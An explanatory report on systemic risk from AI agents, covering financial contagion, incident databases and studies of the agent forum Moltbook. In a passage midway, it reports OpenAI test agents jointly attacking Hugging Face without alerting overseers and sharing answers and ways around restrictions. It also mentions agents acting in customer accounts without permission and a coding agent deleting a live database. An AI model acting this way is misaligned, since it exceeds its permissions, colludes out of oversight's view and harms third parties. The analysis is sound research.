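Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, told the Financial Times in 2023 that an AI-triggered financial crisis within a decade was "nearly unavoidable" without regulation. He imagined investigators tracing the crisis to one model or data supplier that many firms had relied on. He was warning about common exposure, which could lead to a flash crash or to other kinds of crisis.

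Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was more guarded in June 2026. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and consumers mostly let agents recommend purchases but make the payments themselves. She thought this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm to learn which features of an agent's design could lead to herding.

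Breeden also asked, without proposing a rule, whether markets need safeguards that could restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI makes prices collapse, comparing them to circuit breakers and kill switches. A circuit breaker stops a market for everyone, as the exchange did in 2010, and gives buyers time to return, whereas a kill switch turns off particular traders or programs. If AI agents were doing much of the buying, switching them off could remove the orders that were holding the price up. Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes disappeared when automatic halts and loss limits were in place, but that result doesn't show what would happen if a regulator disabled only the AI agents and left the market open.

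After the crash, US regulators chose the first kind of device. The SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares in June 2010, before its staff had finished investigating. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, the staff report that September established little with certainty, except that automatic execution of a large sell order can cause extreme price moves in a stressed market. In 2012 the SEC approved a broader plan, "limit up-limit down", which combines trading pauses with price bands outside which a share cannot trade. These measures act on prices regardless of who or what is trading, so they would apply to AI agents without a new definition of the term.

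Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026) in Milan on 16 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he warned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. He also said that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. He described only one problem as already happening: large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission.

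His other main concern was bank runs. Agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. Representative Bill Foster had told regulators in June 2026 that with AI agents, the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank could have taken seconds instead of hours, Banking Dive reported.

A run of this kind is a more worrying precedent than the flash crash because a bank that has paid out its cash does not recover as quickly as the market, which had rebounded by 3:08 p.m. Each withdrawal also weakens the bank for the remaining depositors, much as early leavers harm the others in Anand and colleagues' fund experiment. However, deposit insurance gives an agent little reason to move an insured balance out of fear, although it does not stop the agent from seeking better rates. Crosman (2026),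 in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal by AI agents unlikely any time soon. Inertia is the less dependable obstacle because a helpful agent would remove it.

The Fed's survey also suggests that agents are only part of what worries officials. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the Fed's contacts named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. They cited cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies, and a slowdown in AI earnings that could drag down share prices. None of these requires AI agents to trigger one another. Breeden also called cyber risk her most immediate concern, and cited as a precedent the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which hit many organisations at once.

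### Triggers and weaknesses

A Bloomberg Opinion column has argued that AI probably lowers the chance of a crash. The experiments give this view some support, but only while the agents receive good information. Hansen and Lee's untuned models herded less than professionals, and Ross and colleagues' agents made prices more accurate until they all received the same false commentary. Crashes could also become less frequent without becoming less severe.

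Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has a different complaint, that a list of triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk. Almost anything can trigger a crisis, and most potential triggers come to nothing, so an analysis has to explain why the system was weak enough for a particular one to matter. The flash crash is good evidence for his point, since the fund's program sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall. Many warnings about AI agents are just lists of triggers, such as a faulty model or a fake headline, with no account of whom the resulting fall in prices would ruin.

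But Danielsson also thinks AI could make crises worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), he and Andreas Uthemann trace crises to three old weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush for the safest and most easily sold assets when survival is at stake, and opacity that makes firms distrust each other. They argue that a firm hit by a shock must either run or stay. If others are going to run, it is better to run first, because the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. AI helps each firm work this out and act on it sooner. That may smooth out small disturbances in calm times, but in a severe disturbance it can compress days or weeks of selling into minutes or hours. This argument is theoretical, and its force depends on how firms instruct their agents. It is compatible with the Bloomberg column, since AI could make crises both rarer and worse.

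Their framework also helps explain why the 2010 crash was so brief. Buyers vanished and traders could not tell what was happening, so illiquidity and opacity were both present. But the fund was not selling to repay a lender, and the crash did not bankrupt a major institution. A firm with assets of 100 invested entirely in E-minis and debts of 95 would have lost all its equity in the fall of just over 5% before the pause. The firm would have recovered almost everything if its lender had waited until 3:08, but if the lender's own agent had seized and sold the holdings at 2:45, the loss would have been permanent and the sale would have pushed the price lower for everyone else.

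Using the 2010 flash crash as a guide to AI agents in general exaggerates how readily errors would feed on each other among agents that share no price. It also draws attention to sudden selling on an exchange, which can halt trading and cancel bad trades, whereas the problems officials have actually seen involve unauthorised access to accounts and flawed updates that reach many firms at once. For trading agents, the crash is a fair guide to the mechanism but not to the outcome.

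The quick recovery depended on conditions that afternoon. The bad news was real but limited, the large order was finite, and buyers still had money. Kirilenko and colleagues note that a similar disturbance struck the US Treasury market in October 2014 and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal". The Treasury market also recovered the same day, but the stock market took much longer to recover from the crash of October 1987. Investors then were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell, which an official inquiry partly blamed for the collapse. The Dow lost almost 23% in one day and took about two years to regain its earlier peak.

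## Incidents and networks observed among real agents

Researchers who study AI agents in ordinary use have much less evidence than investigators of the 2010 crash, who could look up every trade. They rely mainly on incident reports and the public posts of agents on one unusual forum.

### What the incident databases count

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, into 24 kinds of risk. Few incidents can fall under one of these, multi-agent risk, because it belongs to a broader group, failures of AI systems themselves, and the Initiative reports that the "overwhelming majority" of that group falls under lack of capability or robustness. This roughly means that one system did its job badly. In an older sorting of 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database website, 253 of 261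 system failures were of this type, though that scheme had no multi-agent category.

The number is low partly because the models must choose a single category for each incident, so a fraud that several agents carried out together could be classified as fraud. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also checked the models against human reviewers on only ten incidents.

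Databases usually count a connected series of events as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities, and it gives a whole campaign a single record however many systems it hits. A failure that passed through a thousand agents would add one to the total, as would the case of the Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025. Incident counts therefore cannot be used to estimate the reproduction number.

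Failures that involve people are easier to find than failures between agents. A person who loses money or data because of an agent usually notices and may complain, while an agent that receives bad information from another agent may just act on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies 695 incidents in which agents failed in their dealings with people, drawn from two databases that held 3,754 records in total before duplicates were removed. The study looked only for such failures, so its total is not evidence that failures between agents are rare.

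Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing databases rely on voluntary reports and public sources, so they usually lack the agent's reasoning, its browsing history and other sensitive records that an investigator needs to find a cause. Suppose a purchasing agent orders the wrong parts because a supplier's agent sent it a false stock figure. Since the buyer sees only a purchasing error and the supplier only a sale, somebody would have to compare both companies' logs to recognise this as contagion, and neither company has much reason to share them. Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request.

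Other evidence also suggests that the record is incomplete. Reid and colleagues note that the general databases miss the subtler failures that organisations find internally. Thompson's MIT slides, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, state that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

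Which incidents get recorded depends heavily on who is looking. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 285 of the 487 records are vulnerabilities that somebody disclosed or attacks that researchers demonstrated, and only five of those did real harm. So a short list of multi-agent incidents is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, though it is no reason to think they are common.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

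In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were meant to be isolated from each other shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

The episode shows that serious multi-agent incidents also happen outside simulations. It also suggests that they could easily go unnoticed. Investigators found no agent that had alerted OpenAI. They had far better records than the public databases do, but the outside team could examine only a narrow slice of the episode and relied on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence. A small company might never discover that its agents had been in contact with another firm's.

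The case is much weaker evidence of how often such things happen. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on an extremely hard test, and a bank or an airline does not use agents that way. It is also unclear how the agents came together. Wu and colleagues, the Tencent researchers, suspect an unrecognised channel between the test runs, but they note that common inputs or independent discovery could also explain why the agents converged on the board. If the agents all found the board because they had the same task and the same model, this was a case of common exposure.

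The later events look more like influence. One agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But the figure of 700 cannot establish contagion in the strict sense, because some of those agents might have tried the same thing alone.

Wu and colleagues also describe a similar episode, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. In some of the posts, the agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. The researchers then examined 14 public setups for testing agents and confirmed that in at least one, runs that looked separate could exchange data by default. A map of an agent network based on the links its designers intended may therefore miss the most important links.

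### Clusters that look like cascades

The opposite mistake is to see a chain where there is none. If separate computer outages hit a software company, two banks, an airline and a government agency in the same week, many people would suspect a cascade, possibly one that AI had started.

Unconnected events cluster more often than people expect. As a made-up example, suppose that major outages occur independently, at an average of one a week. The chance of five or more in any given week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. A cluster alone is therefore poor evidence of a cascade.

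Outages can share an origin without forming a cascade. If all five organisations had broken their own systems while rushing to patch the same software flaw, their outages would have come from common exposure.

### Three maps of one forum

Incident reports rarely record who was in contact with whom, so researchers studying the network topology of real agents have turned to Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch.

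For *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the forum's first twelve days. Their first map links two agents if both posted in the same community at least once. This produced about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or more than 60% of all possible pairs. The average agent had around 6,300 links, even though two thirds of the agents had posted only once. Nearly all of the links came from one general community. When Price and colleagues left out every community with more than 100 members, only 804 agents remained, in 99 clusters with few links between them.

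Another map linked each commenter to the author of the post. It had 14,067 agents, and the average agent had about 15 links. This map seems the most relevant to contagion, because a comment is at least some evidence that one agent read what another wrote. Only about 1% of the links ran in both directions, so attention mostly flowed one way, towards a few popular authors.

An epidemic model's results depend heavily on which map it uses. If every link counted as one contact and the chance of adoption stayed the same, the reproduction number would be about 400 times higher on the first map than on the comment map. On the map without large communities, most outbreaks would probably end inside the cluster where they started. All three maps come from the same twelve days of data, so these differences illustrate the sensitivity to definitions that Johnson warned about.

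None of the maps is complete either. The forum's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post, so the maps are missing an unknown number of links from the busiest discussions. It also left out replies to comments and the names of voters, giving only vote totals. It had no record of agents that only read, so an agent that read a false claim on Moltbook and then acted on it somewhere else would not appear on any map.

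Price and colleagues also could not tell which accounts people were running. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to infer this from the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so Li reasoned that steady posting suggests an autonomous agent and erratic posting suggests a person who steps in. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Security researchers had already found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed.

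Timing is an imperfect test of human involvement. Accounts with erratic timing were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents in again, which supports Li's method. But promotional language and other content that might suggest human involvement were no more common among these accounts than among others. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different aspects of human involvement, but one of them may instead be a poor measure of it.

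Li's most important finding for contagion may be that four closely coordinated accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the forum cracked down. If one person runs dozens of agents that all begin to promote the same cryptocurrency, the pattern looks like rapid spread on a map, but the agents are only following the same owner.

### Whether negativity spreads

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026), the largest study of spread on Moltbook, used a language classifier to label the tone of 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. The classifier matched human judgment on 84% of a 300-item test sample.

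Negative posts attracted 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. Of the replies to negative items, 29.7% were negative and 53.4% were neutral. To test whether the negative share exceeded chance, the researchers matched each reply with a random parent, and the share fell by ten percentage points to 19.7%.

They also tested whether a bad day on the forum led to a worse one. The average tone of posts had a correlation of 0.55 with the average tone of comments on the same day, and 0.54 with that of comments on the next day. If moods had been building up over time, the next-day correlation should have been higher. But the test would miss negativity that spread and died out within a day, which could happen many times because the median account's visible activity lasted less than three minutes in Price and colleagues' data. The two correlations might be nearly equal because the topics the agents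 discussed changed slowly.

Ben Chaabane and colleagues treat negativity as persistent only if more than half of the replies to negative items are negative. That is the wrong threshold for an epidemic, because spread also depends on the number of replies. At a negative-reply rate of 29.7%, a negative post with four replies would produce 1.2 negative replies on average, so negativity would grow if each of those also drew four replies.

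Moltbook is far below that level. Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, and 1.54 × 0.297 gives 0.46 negative replies per negative post. If that roughly approximates the reproduction number, negativity dies out. Counting only the ten extra percentage points gives about 0.15.

This estimate is rough. The 1.54 seems to include replies to other comments, which would make 0.46 too high. But the estimate could also be too low, because it ignores that an agent might read a negative post and start a negative discussion elsewhere. An average can also hide a small group of agents whose posts draw hundreds of replies and among whom negativity could persist.

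A better count of replies would not show whether agents influence one another or are merely similar. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011), the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that researchers generally cannot separate influence from similarity using only data on who is connected to whom and how they behave. If a trait that researchers cannot see affects both who people form ties with and how they behave, connected people will behave alike even if none of them influences another.

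Moltbook's numbers could easily arise without agents influencing one another. Suppose gloomy agents write a fifth of all replies and cheerful agents write the rest. Whatever they read, gloomy agents reply negatively 60% of the time and cheerful agents 10% of the time, so 20% of all replies are negative. Now suppose gloomy agents seek out negative posts and write 40% of the replies there. Then 30% of those replies are negative (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%), almost exactly the share Ben chaabane and colleagues observed. Shuffling the parents would bring the share back to 20%, because it removes the effect of similarity along with any effect of influence.

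When the researchers removed the most active 10% of agents, the share of negative replies to negative items fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. Much of the extra negativity may therefore come from a small group of busy accounts that habitually write negatively.

One advantage of studying AI agents rather than people is that the hidden trait is often written down. Many Moltbook agents have a file that describes their personality. An operator could give two copies of the same agent the same file, show only one of them the negative post, and compare what they write. Shalizi and Thomas's result concerns what observation alone can establish, so it would not apply to this experiment.

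### A fragile network and an incomplete one

More worryingly, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, found that Moltbook's network is fragile when the accounts that comment most widely are removed. They mapped comments among 39,924 accounts and then deleted accounts from this map. When they deleted a random 20%, the largest connected group kept 78% of its original size, so almost all of the remaining accounts were still connected. Deleting the 1% of accounts that commented on the most others reduced the group to 75% of its original size, and deleting the top 20% reduced it to 15%.

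This does not contradict the sentiment study, because Sodano and colleagues measured the loss of connections, not the spread of failures. They chose which accounts to delete, and no deletion caused another. The result may even suggest a way to limit contagion. If false claims travel along comments, suspending a few hundred of the busiest commenters would remove many of the routes those claims take, much as Haldane and May hoped to contain a banking crisis by concentrating on super-spreaders. But losing these accounts could also disrupt anything useful that relies on them, including corrections.

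Defenders of the analogy can reasonably argue that even maps this partial are useful for judging contagion, since banking researchers have rarely had complete maps either. Supervisors often know how much each bank has lent to and borrowed from other banks in total, but not who lent to whom. Researchers then estimate the individual loans, most often by spreading each bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow.

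The method for filling in missing loan data can decide the result. Suppose bank A has lent 12 in total, bank E has lent 24, and three other banks have borrowed 12 each. On an even map, A has lent 4 to each borrower. On a concentrated map that fits the same totals, A has lent all 12 to one borrower, and E has lent 12 to each of the other two. Suppose A has equity of 6 and one of the borrowers fails and repays nothing. On the even map, A loses 4 and survives. On the concentrated map, A loses 12 and fails if that borrower is the one it lent to.

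*Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2015) compared a map of real loans with two maps estimated from partial data, one that spread loans evenly and one that concentrated them. In stress tests, the even map underestimated contagion and the concentrated map overestimated it, so together they gave a range that supervisors can use.

The reply shows that an incomplete map can be useful, but the bank maps were useful because every reconstruction of the loans had to match totals from the banks' accounts. Nobody outside Moltbook knows how many posts each agent read or acted on, so there are no such totals for a map to match, and the true pattern of contact could differ greatly from anything that Price and colleagues drew. Operators of agents could supply these totals without revealing the content of any message, by counting how many messages their agents receive from other organisations'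 agents and how many of those lead to an action.
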